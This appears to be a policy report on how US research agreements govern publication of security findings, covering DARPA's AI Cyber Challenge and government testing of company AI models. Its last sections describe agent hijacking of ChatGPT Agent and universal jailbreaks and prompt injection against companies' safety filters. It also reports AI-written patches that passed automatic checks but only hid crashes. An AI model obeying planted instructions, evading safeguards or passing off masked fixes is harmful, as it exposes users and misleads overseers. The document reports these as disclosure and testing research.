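A procurement contract buys something for the government's own use, such as a security test of an agency's network. The agency pays and sets the requirements, and the contractor supplies the people. Bayh-Dole governs inventions under most research contracts, but the rules on publication can be very different from those for grants. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a contract without prior written approval from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. Contractors must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release.

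The clause exempts projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, so it does not contradict NSDD-189, but it shifts the burden from the agency to the researchers. Under the directive, an agency that wants to restrict unclassified fundamental research has to classify it or find a statute that allows the restriction. The clause instead makes researchers without the written determination ask permission before they disclose anything, and an official who is unsure can delay them by not answering.

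Agencies also have a category called controlled unclassified information, for material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to protect. Details of an unpatched flaw in a government system could easily fall into it. A researcher who receives such information, or is expected to produce it under a contract, must follow rules on how it is stored and who may see it. Defense documents may also carry markings, called distribution statements, that limit who can receive them.

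Universities differ on which publication restrictions they accept. The University of Louisville does not object to a sponsor's review, a delay of typically no more than 90 days, or a request to remove information that the sponsor supplied in confidence. But if the government classifies a sensitive project after it has begun, the university considers that grounds to end the contract.

An "other transaction" is an agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Congress first gave NASA the power to make such agreements in 1958, and the Defense Department now uses them to attract companies that dislike procurement rules. The government usually pays most of the cost. For a prototype, the other parties may have to pay at least a third, unless, for example, a company new to defence work takes a significant part. Bayh-Dole covers only contracts, grants and cooperative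 agreements, so the parties to an other transaction negotiate their own terms on inventions and publication. An AI company could negotiate to keep its model's weights out of any report, or an agency could insist on publication. Outsiders can seldom tell which side got its way, and for five years the department can refuse public requests for the confidential technical information that companies submitted.

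In a prize contest, entrants supply the people and equipment and bear much of the risk, and the government pays for results. The general federal prize law bars the government from gaining an interest in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent. But an agency can make consent a condition of entry, and DARPA did something similar when it required AI Cyber Challenge teams to publish their tools. A prize is a convenient way to pay for work that will be made public, because companies that would reject such a condition in a negotiation can stay out of the contest.

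### Cooperative research and development agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is for work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Congress created it in 1986, and the rules are in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The partner can be a company, university, foundation, state or local government, or individual. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property. The partner can also give the laboratory money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner.

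Suppose a national laboratory and an AI company want to know whether the company's model can find flaws in the controllers that run water pumps. The company could contribute the model, some engineers and a fee, and the laboratory could contribute the controllers and people who understand them. A small company that needed to be paid for its time would need another form of agreement. If a contractor runs the laboratory, as at most Energy Department laboratories, the department must normally approve the agreement first and has 30 days to respond.

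Ownership of an invention depends on who made it. If only the company's employees made it, the company keeps title and normally gives the government a licence for research and other government purposes. If a laboratory employee helped make it, the laboratory can license it or assign it to the company, and must give the company the option of an exclusive licence in a field of use agreed beforehand. In the example, the field might be water systems, and the laboratory could still license the method to a railway. The government keeps a free licence.

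Even after granting a company an exclusive licence, the government can require it to license somebody else, but only in exceptional circumstances. These include the company not reasonably meeting a health or safety need, or breaking a promise to manufacture mainly in the United States.

The statute bars the laboratory indefinitely from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the partner. If the project itself produces information that would have counted as either had it come from the partner, the agency or laboratory director may withhold it for up to five years after it is developed, including from public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021, an agency has been able to authorise up to 30 years in total if the information, such as nuclear technology, could reasonably need that long to reach the market.

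Congress wrote these rules for commercial know-how, and they are poorly suited to information about flaws. If the laboratory finds a weakness in the company's unreleased model, describing it may reveal the company's secrets, so the unlimited ban could apply. The agreements under which government laboratories test companies' models raise similar questions. If the joint tool finds a flaw in a controller that a third company makes, the finding is not the partner's secret. A partner that sells protection against such flaws could still argue that the finding has commercial value and ask for the five-year restriction, which is about 20 times as long as a 90-day embargo. The 30-year period would be hard to justify because it depends on the time needed to commercialise something, and a flaw mainly needs to be fixed.

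These provisions do not prevent the laboratory from privately telling a manufacturer about a flaw that the joint tool finds, as long as this does not reveal the partner's secrets. The protection for results is also optional. A CRADA can therefore allow coordinated disclosure, but the partners need to write it into the agreement before they start, when neither knows whose product will turn out to be vulnerable.

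Outsiders can work out a good deal about a project if they know it is a CRADA. In April 2026, Inertia Enterprises (2026), a fusion energy company, announced that it had signed one with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California for research on laser components. It also announced two Strategic Partnership Projects, under which laboratory staff help to design and develop its fuel targets, and a licence to nearly 200 patents, with exclusive rights to some inventions. Readers could tell from the announcement, without seeing the contracts, that the rules above applied to the laser research.

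### Federally funded research centres

A federally funded research and development centre is an institution that the government funds long term but a university, non-profit body or company runs. The Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, is one of these. Carnegie Mellon University operates it, the Defense Department sponsors it, and the Department of Homeland Security has funded CERT/CC's published guidance, according to a notice by the Software Engineering Institute (2025). Defense Daily's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $2.7 Billion Extension From DoD* describes a five-year contract extension worth up to $2.7 billion.

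Such a centre can do work that an ordinary university department would refuse, and its government sponsor can have a say in what it releases. Carnegie Mellon University defines "restricted research" as all classified work and anything that requires a publication delay of more than six months. It considers such research inappropriate in its ordinary departments, but the institute has separate status as a "semi-autonomous unit". Two university employees could therefore find the same flaw and have different rights to publish it. CERT/CC still publishes a great deal, and a sponsor that wants software makers to fix flaws has good reason to let it.

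Livermore is also a federally funded centre, but the Energy Department owns the site and a contractor runs it. Bayh-Dole lets the department withhold title to inventions from weapons programmes from the contractors that run its weapons laboratories. On software, Berkeley Lab's *Open Source Software* explains that the lab, which the University of California runs for the department, can license only intellectual property it controls, subject to the department's regulations. A national laboratory researcher who wants to post a flaw-finding tool online may therefore need approval that a university colleague does not need.

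### Amazon and Carnegie Mellon

Companies can also fund university research directly, without a federal agreement. In September 2026, CyLab (2026), Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, announced that Amazon would become a founding sponsor of its Cyber Autonomy Initiative. The initiative studies AI systems that attack and defend computer networks, and plans a Cyber Autonomy Arena where researchers can set complete attack and defence systems against one another under realistic conditions.

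Amazon can work directly with the researchers, give an industry view on the direction of research and take part in technical advisory work. CyLab expects the technology to be open source, and organisations will be able to adapt parts of it privately for their own systems. The networking company Aryaka, an earlier CyLab sponsor, provided money and industry experts under a similar arrangement, with the hope of releasing the results as open source, according to Dark Reading's *Aryaka, Carnegie Mellon's CyLab to Research New Threat Mitigation Techniques*.

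The amount Amazon is paying and the text of its contract do not appear to be public. Carnegie Mellon University publishes its usual terms for companies in its *Terms Sheet*, though Amazon's may differ. Under these terms, the university owns whatever its own people invent. The company can evaluate the invention internally and has 180 days to ask for a commercial licence, during which the university will not negotiate with anyone else. The company also gets 30 days to read a paper before publication, and can delay it for up to another 60 days to file patents. Student theses are exempt. Faculty may insist on a shorter delay, since the university's *Publication Policy* notes that they normally refuse delays of more than 30 days before submission.

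If those terms applied and a CyLab researcher found a flaw in one of Amazon's cloud products, Amazon would learn of it up to 30 days before publication but could not stop the paper. It could only ask for the removal of confidential information it had supplied. That would give Amazon some protection if it had provided source code, but very little if the researcher had attacked the product from outside with only the access any customer has.

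The open-source plan also makes the exclusive licence less useful to a sponsor, because anyone will be able to use the code. A sponsor probably gains more from influence over the research and early contact with the researchers. Openness also carries a risk for the public, because the Arena's organisers want contributors to share attacks as well as defences. They will have to decide what to do with an attack that also works on real, unpatched software.

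### Lawrence Livermore and Auburn

On 6 November 2026, Livermore signed a long-term partnership with Auburn University in Alabama, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government business. The partnership covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, advanced manufacturing, biology and agriculture, and defence and space. Livermore's Cyber and Infrastructure Resilience programme will work with Auburn's McCrary Institute on protecting office networks and the systems that run power and water equipment. The institute's new Edge Lab, whose staff will include students, will test defences under realistic conditions. The partners stress the need to test new technologies, including large language models, before anyone uses them in essential systems.

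The aims, research areas and planned exchanges of staff and students in Auburn's deal with Lawrence Livermore are public. Its legal form and its terms on money, inventions and publication do not appear to be. An image caption in Opelika-Auburn News' *McCrary Institute and Lawrence Livermore form alliance* (2026) calls the deal a "strategic alliance agreement", which is not one of the statutory forms. UC Merced signed a "Strategic Partnership Agreement" with Livermore in June (UC Merced, 2026). Auburn also has a memorandum of understanding with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which one of its professors described as a way to make joint research proposals easier. The Livermore deal looks like a similar framework, with separate agreements to follow for each project.

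Those later agreements will matter a great deal if the Edge Lab finds, say, a flaw in a relay that many electricity companies use. If the project is a CRADA, the partners may be able to withhold the finding for up to five years. If Livermore pays Auburn through a subcontract, the Bayh-Dole Act, which covers subcontracts, gives Auburn a claim to its inventions, but the subcontract may require approval before publication. If the Energy Department pays through a grant and the work counts as fundamental research, Auburn can normally publish when it likes. Federal law also lets the department designate sensitive information about the power grid that an agency holds, which exempts it from public records requests. The designation could cover information about the flaw even if the project agreement allowed publication.

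Auburn's partners in the energy industry have their own interest in who hears about flaws first. The McCrary Institute leads a regional cybersecurity centre with Energy Department backing, and it plans to use those contacts to introduce Livermore's researchers and tools to energy companies. Companies that expect early warning of flaws may lend equipment more readily than those that expect to read about them in a paper. A published rule on who hears first would help and would not require the partners to reveal anything about a particular flaw.

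### British and European terms

British and EU public funders have default terms similar to those of American grants. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, generally lets the universities it funds own their inventions. Since April 2022 it has required them to make journal papers free to read on publication.

In Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, each partner owns the results it produces and has to make them public as soon as feasible, subject to patent protection, security rules and the partners' legitimate interests. A partner that wants to publish must normally give the others 15 days' notice, and they can object if they show that publication would significantly harm their interests. A company in an EU project has less time to read a paper than a sponsor has under Carnegie Mellon's usual terms, but stronger grounds for stopping it. If the subject is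 sensitive, the EU can also limit who reads a project's reports, or classify them.

### The forms compared

The table gives the usual position under each US form, though negotiators can change much of it.

| Form | Who pays | Who supplies people and equipment | Who owns inventions | Who can delay or forbid publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Agency | Recipient | Recipient, with a government licence | Normally nobody, unless the agency classifies the work or a statute applies |
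| Cooperative agreement | Agency | Recipient, with substantial agency involvement | Recipient, with a government licence | As for a grant, plus any terms the recipient accepts |
| Procurement contract | Agency | Contractor | Usually the contractor, with a government licence | Contracting officer, if the contract requires approval |
| Other transaction | Agency, sometimes with the company | Mostly the company | Whoever the parties agree on | Whoever the parties agree on |
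| CRADA | Partner, and the laboratory for its own costs; no federal money goes to the partner | Both | The inventor's side; the partner has an option on laboratory inventions | Agency or laboratory, for up to 5 years (rarely 30); no time limit for the partner's secrets |
| Prize contest | Agency, for results; entrants bear much of the cost | Entrants | Entrants, unless they consent otherwise | Entrants, unless the rules require publication |
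| Federally funded research centre | Sponsoring agency | Operator, sometimes on a government-owned site | Usually the operator, with exceptions for weapons work | Sponsoring agency |
| University centre with company sponsors (Carnegie Mellon's usual terms) | Companies | Mostly the university | Each side owns what its own people invent | Sponsor, for 30 days, plus up to 60 for patents |

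## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a contest that required open-source tools

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a contest in which universities and companies built AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Finalists had to publish their systems. More than a year later, there is some evidence about who used the tools and what they did with them.

### Entrants, funding and the open-source rule

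DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, joined in March 2024, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, and the final included software that hospitals use. An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs in a controlled testbed. Team Atlanta, which won the new contest, explains in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that DARPA now wanted systems that worked on real software, and offered finalists help commercialising them.

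DARPA planned to award $29.5 million, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). Up to seven small businesses would each get $1 million for a written proposal. The top seven semifinalists would each get $2 million, and the top three finalists would get $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Teams could come from universities or companies, or have no affiliation, but each needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident. Government bodies could not enter.

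AI companies took part as suppliers. The rules barred organisations from competing if they had signed a CRADA with DARPA to support the contest. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 worth of access to their models, or $50,000 per finalist, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft gave the teams cloud computing for the semifinal, and Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) advised organisers and teams throughout. Google also helped design the tasks and built its own system to try out the contest (Google, 2024).

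Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers had planted 59 flaws in five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the Nginx web server. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, reported that the systems found 22 of the flaws and patched 15. Team Atlanta's system also found a real flaw in the SQLite database engine, which SQLite's programmers fixed. DARPA then named the seven finalists (DARPA, 2024).

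A team that accepted a semifinal prize agreed to release both its semifinal and final systems under an open-source licence within two weeks of the final. If a team failed to do so, DARPA could publish the system, since finalists had to hand over their source code. The rule exempted intellectual property that predated the contest and any commercial product a system relied on. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required teams to publish the weights of models they trained, but allowed them to show the training data only to the organisers.

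A team whose system used Claude or GPT had to publish the code that queried the model, but not the model itself. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Most of the published systems therefore can't do much without a commercial model or a substitute for one.

### What a competing system did

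The scored round of the final lasted about 143 hours, and the rules forbade human help while it ran. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers sent out 53 tasks based on real projects written in C and Java. Some tasks covered flaws anywhere in a program, while others covered only flaws that a proposed change would introduce or expose.

Zhang and colleagues read the code of all seven finalists and had access to the organisers' records. Some of the researchers belonged to finalist teams, including Team Atlanta, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest with DARPA. They are therefore not neutral, but they describe the teams' failures in detail, including Team Atlanta's.

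A typical system first listed suspicious places in the code, using a language model and older tools that search source code for known patterns of mistakes. One such place might be a function that reads forms embedded in PDF files.

The system next looked for an input that would break the function. The organisers supplied harnesses, small programs that pass data to one part of a project. The usual method is fuzzing, which runs a harness repeatedly with slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Random changes seldom produce a valid PDF with a form inside, so the program rejects most of the files before they reach the function. Language models helped because they could read the code, work out the required format and write a short script to generate suitable files. Some teams used one AI agent to reach the suspicious line and another to make it fail.

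When an input crashed the program, the system ran it again to confirm the flaw, usually with a sanitizer. This is a tool that stops a program when it does something illegal, such as writing outside its memory. The input then served as the proof of concept. DARPA accepted it only if the crash happened reliably and came from the project's own code rather than the harness. A flaw that caused no crash, such as a web page showing one customer another's invoices, would normally not have counted.

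The system then gave a language model the crash report and let it search the code for the cause and write a patch. The system rebuilt the project, checked that the input no longer caused a crash, and usually ran the project's own tests. If any of this failed, it returned the result to the model, which tried again. Team Atlanta ran eight different patching agents and stopped when one produced a valid patch. The organisers repeated the checks and also tested each patch against all the teams' crashing inputs for the same flaw, which exposed patches that blocked only one route to it.

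### How the scoring worked

The organisers based points on how much developer time a correct submission would save. A proof of concept earned 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6. Teams also received outside reports of supposed flaws, some of them false, and earned 0.5 to 1 point for judging a report correctly. Linking the proof, patch and report that belonged to the same flaw could earn up to 7 points, but a wrong link could lose a team as many. Proofs, patches and judgments lost value over time, and a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one.

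Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. A team lost almost none of its points for a task if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if half were correct, and 13% if 40% were correct. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. Teams could therefore take some chances with little penalty, but they lost far more if they submitted whatever their models produced.

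Before the penalty for inaccuracy, Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, had about 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220. Theori lost 16 points and fell from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

| Team | Background | Final score | Announced release of its system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities | 392.8 | 8 August 2025 |
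| Trail of Bits | Security company | 219.4 | 8 August 2025 |
| Theori | Security company | 210.7 | 8 August 2025 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | University researchers | 153.7 | 10 August 2025 |
| Shellphish | University researchers | 135.9 | 8 August 2025 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | University researchers | 105.0 | 24 August 2025 |
| Lacrosse | Industry researchers | 9.6 | 24 August 2025 |

Team Atlanta earned 171 points for patches and only 80 for finding flaws, so the scoring did reward repair more heavily, as DARPA intended.

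### What the systems found

The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted for the final. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
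| Real flaws announced | 1 | 18 |

The final used different projects and changed some of the rules, so better AI does not account for all of the improvement. The results also combine the work of all the teams, and no single team did as well. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that its own system found 28 flaws and patched 19. Nobody had planted the 18 real flaws, and the teams provided patches for 11 of them.

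DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of each successful submission (a proof, a patch, a judgment or a link), not the cost of checking a program. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models, and their systems went through 54 million lines of code. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they had found by the time of the announcement. A single user might pay less, because the seven teams often found the same flaws, but the total leaves out the cost of two years of development.

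Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were. Ordinary fuzzing, aimed at harnesses they knew to be vulnerable, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when they gave it the crashing inputs. They conclude that a system reliably applying these basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Teams had difficulty keeping their systems running reliably. The compiled files for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped scoring partway through. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. The scores therefore reflect engineering at least as much as AI.

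Claude Code wrote 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human experts judged 20 of them wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, or blocked only one way of triggering it. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The most accurate of the higher-scoring systems did better, but about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were unsuccessful. Since a patch points attackers to the flaw, publishing an incomplete one may leave users worse off.

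### Telling the maintainers

The open-source rule covered the tools, and the organisers handled the real flaws separately, through coordinated disclosure. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges security work for open-source projects. OSTIF chose the security company Ada Logics to reproduce each suspected flaw before anyone contacted a maintainer about it. Ada Logics and Kudu Dynamics then privately sent maintainers the proofs and advice on repair, in several cases with a patch that one of the systems had written. They kept the details secret until a fix came out or 90 days had passed.

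The number of real flaws depends on who counted and when. Zhang and colleagues list 25 flaws in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of these flaws. *Hack to the Future*, by OSTIF's Helen Woeste, reports 27 issues that engineers reproduced, but some did not matter for security. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they don't treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Other issues had disappeared because the projects had since changed their code. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation before they report anything.

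The organisers could have disclosed the flaws sooner. The scored round was due to open on 26 June 2025, and Zhang and colleagues say disclosure began shortly after the August final. If both dates are right, maintainers waited about six weeks to hear of flaws that were already in the contest's records. DARPA also told teams to keep the round's data private until it announced the results. A contest needs that rule to be fair, but the rule doesn't help people who use the vulnerable software.

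The release of the tools also overlapped with the embargo. Four systems were public by 8 August, while the organisers were still disclosing the real flaws, and anyone could have run the systems on the same projects. Teams also gave some projects their harnesses before Ada Logics had finished checking the findings, and Woeste thinks the projects probably used them to rediscover and fix the same flaws. The organisers were more careful with the contest's data. Carney planned to release it in October 2025, once maintainers had heard about the flaws, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for DARPA to release it officially.

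### What the release achieved

All seven systems are now open source. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* also offers the contest's tasks and the software used to run the contest. Outsiders found the systems hard to use at first, because the teams had built them for large groups of cloud computers and budgets that few volunteers have. Georgia Tech has since developed OSS-CRS, a framework that runs Team Atlanta's system on a laptop and can combine it with other finalists' systems. OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system.

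DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, and no more than $10,000 per project. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had received $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Some teams have published their own totals. FuzzingBrain lists 62 flaws, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. It rates 22 of the 62 as high or critical severity. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and that 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 elsewhere. These totals may overlap with the 83.

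This work is useful, but it is weak evidence for the open-source rule, because the teams already had their own systems and could have done all of it without publishing anything. The benefits that depended on publication are smaller so far. Zhang and colleagues could check the teams' claims against their code, Georgia Tech could combine rival systems, and maintainers can run the tools without asking permission.

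Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology, even with DARPA making introductions. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission. Theori now sells its system commercially as Xint. Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices, but had to build a new system because the devices' software usually comes as machine code.

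### Whether the tools help attackers

One objection is that attackers can download the systems too. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that tools like these could give attackers an advantage if they got access to the same data. An attacker doesn't need the half of the system that writes patches and can delete it. Zhang and colleagues accept that someone could adapt the designs to generate exploits.

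They reply that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can use them to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This argument is sound for projects whose maintainers run the tools or receive reports from people who do. It is weaker for the many projects that nobody is checking, and weaker still for equipment whose operators can't install patches quickly.

There are better reasons to think the release did little harm. The systems produce crashing inputs rather than working exploits, and they gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. After the semifinal, Alfredo Ortega (2024) wrote to the oss-sec mailing list that almost six months earlier he had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system with a commercial model and a simple tool that he had already published.

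Zhang and colleagues name possible kinds of misuse but describe no actual case, and neither Woeste nor Cybersecurity Dive mentions one. The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because attackers have no reason to say which tool they used.

### How far the 2025 results still hold

The finalists relied on models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. All of them completed its vulnerability research tasks, and half produced working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% at writing exploits.

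In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute gave them a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the start easier than intended. The $168 is close to what the 2025 finalists spent on one successful submission, though breaking into a network is a different task from finding flaws in source code.

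The share of planted flaws that the finalists found is therefore a poor guide to what AI can find now. The contest's lessons about patches remain more useful. OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a programme in which engineers use AI to help maintainers fix flaws. On 25 October 2026, its dashboard showed 1,995 findings in 68 projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas* (2026). The programme had written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 466. Trail of Bits also reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had adopted and found 21 cases in which a change had broken something else, such as a working feature or the build. In the contest, the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but no maintainer had to agree to the patches.

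Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make simpler systems possible, though they think fuzzers and other conventional tools will still be needed to catch the models' mistakes. If they are right, the same open-source rule would release less of what makes these systems effective today. The rule exempted commercial products, but in 2025 the teams' own engineering still made a large difference to the results. The most capable commercial models now do more of the work, and some are open only to approved users. OpenAI, for example, limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders and monitors how they use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*.

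Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may matter more than DARPA's open-source rule. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Cade Metz reports that the security company Tenzai used models from Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks. Both attackers and defenders can plug such a model into one of the DARPA systems without an AI company's approval.

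## Government testing of company models: findings reported in private

DARPA could require open tools because it was offering prizes. Government bodies that test unreleased AI models have less to bargain with. They can test a model only if its developer gives them access, and when they find a weakness, they usually report it to the developer and let the developer decide what to make public.

### The agreements with American companies

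In the United States, a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, tests company models. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would also work with the companies to study how to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest improvements.

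In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported his complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. He told the centre to focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats, but it continued to test American models.

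CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. CAISI may evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do joint research with the companies. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could help someone break into a network if it refuses the request. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, some of them on unreleased models.

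In late September, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. That autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Neither the centre nor the companies appear to have announced any change to the agreements since October. That month, OpenAI also agreed to work on evaluations and security flaws with NASK, a Polish research institute, according to The News International's *OpenAI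 partners with Poland’s NASK to strengthen AI safety*.

Neither the agreements nor a list of the models tested appears to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know what the renegotiation changed, whether a company can veto a report, or what CAISI may do if a company ignores a finding. The agreements' legal form is also unclear. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding but used only the word "agreements" in 2026. If they are CRADAs, the indefinite ban on disclosing a partner's trade secrets could cover some of the findings.

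### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer and act on websites for its user. OpenAI released it in July 2025. Early access helped CAISI's testers understand how the system worked, and they then attacked the released product.

The testers found two previously unreported software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads to make it stop following its user. The combined attack worked about half the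 time. The testers had also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 12 September, roughly two months after the release. It explained what an attacker could have done and how often the attack worked, but left out the code and other details needed to repeat it. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentioned "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' own posts. OpenAI therefore wrote the only detailed account of an attack that a government team had discovered.

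This was coordinated disclosure, and it probably protected ChatGPT's users, who did not need to install a fix, as well as any method could have. It is less clear how well it protected people who use other companies' agents. The two software flaws were specific to OpenAI's product, but other developers' agents also read web pages and can also be hijacked. Neither OpenAI nor NIST mentions a warning to other developers, though CAISI may have given one privately.

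At a 50% success rate, an attacker who could try three times on the same user would succeed at least once in about 88% of cases (1 − 0.5³), if each attempt were independent. If the testers had stopped after their first analysis, they would have reported two bugs of little importance.

### Weaknesses in the companies' filters

Most of the other findings from 2025 concern safeguards rather than ordinary software. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that look for jailbreaks and block them. AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards meant to keep people from getting help making biological weapons.

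The companies gave these testers much more access than customers get. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them prototypes of its filters, models with no protection, and documents describing the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. Testers could also see the filters' score for each piece of text, so they knew at once whether a change to an attack had helped. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out.

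| System tested | Tester | Kind of weakness | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Two software flaws, combined with agent hijacking | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | AISI | Universal jailbreaks, and settings that let harmful material past moderation | Changed the product, its enforcement and the training of its filters |
| Anthropic's filters | CAISI and AISI | Prompt injection, meaning text that misleads the filter | Patched |
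| Anthropic's filters | CAISI and AISI | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful content | Redesigned the safeguards |
| Anthropic's filters | CAISI and AISI | A universal jailbreak that an automated system refined | Was still using it to improve the filters in September 2025 |

A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single answer. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI would strengthen a safeguard, and AISI would attack it again. According to OpenAI, AISI judged by the end that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would trigger so many alerts that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they succeeded.

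That judgement is encouraging, but OpenAI published it. Neither company reported how often the jailbreaks worked before and after the changes, so readers can tell that the safeguards improved but not by how much.

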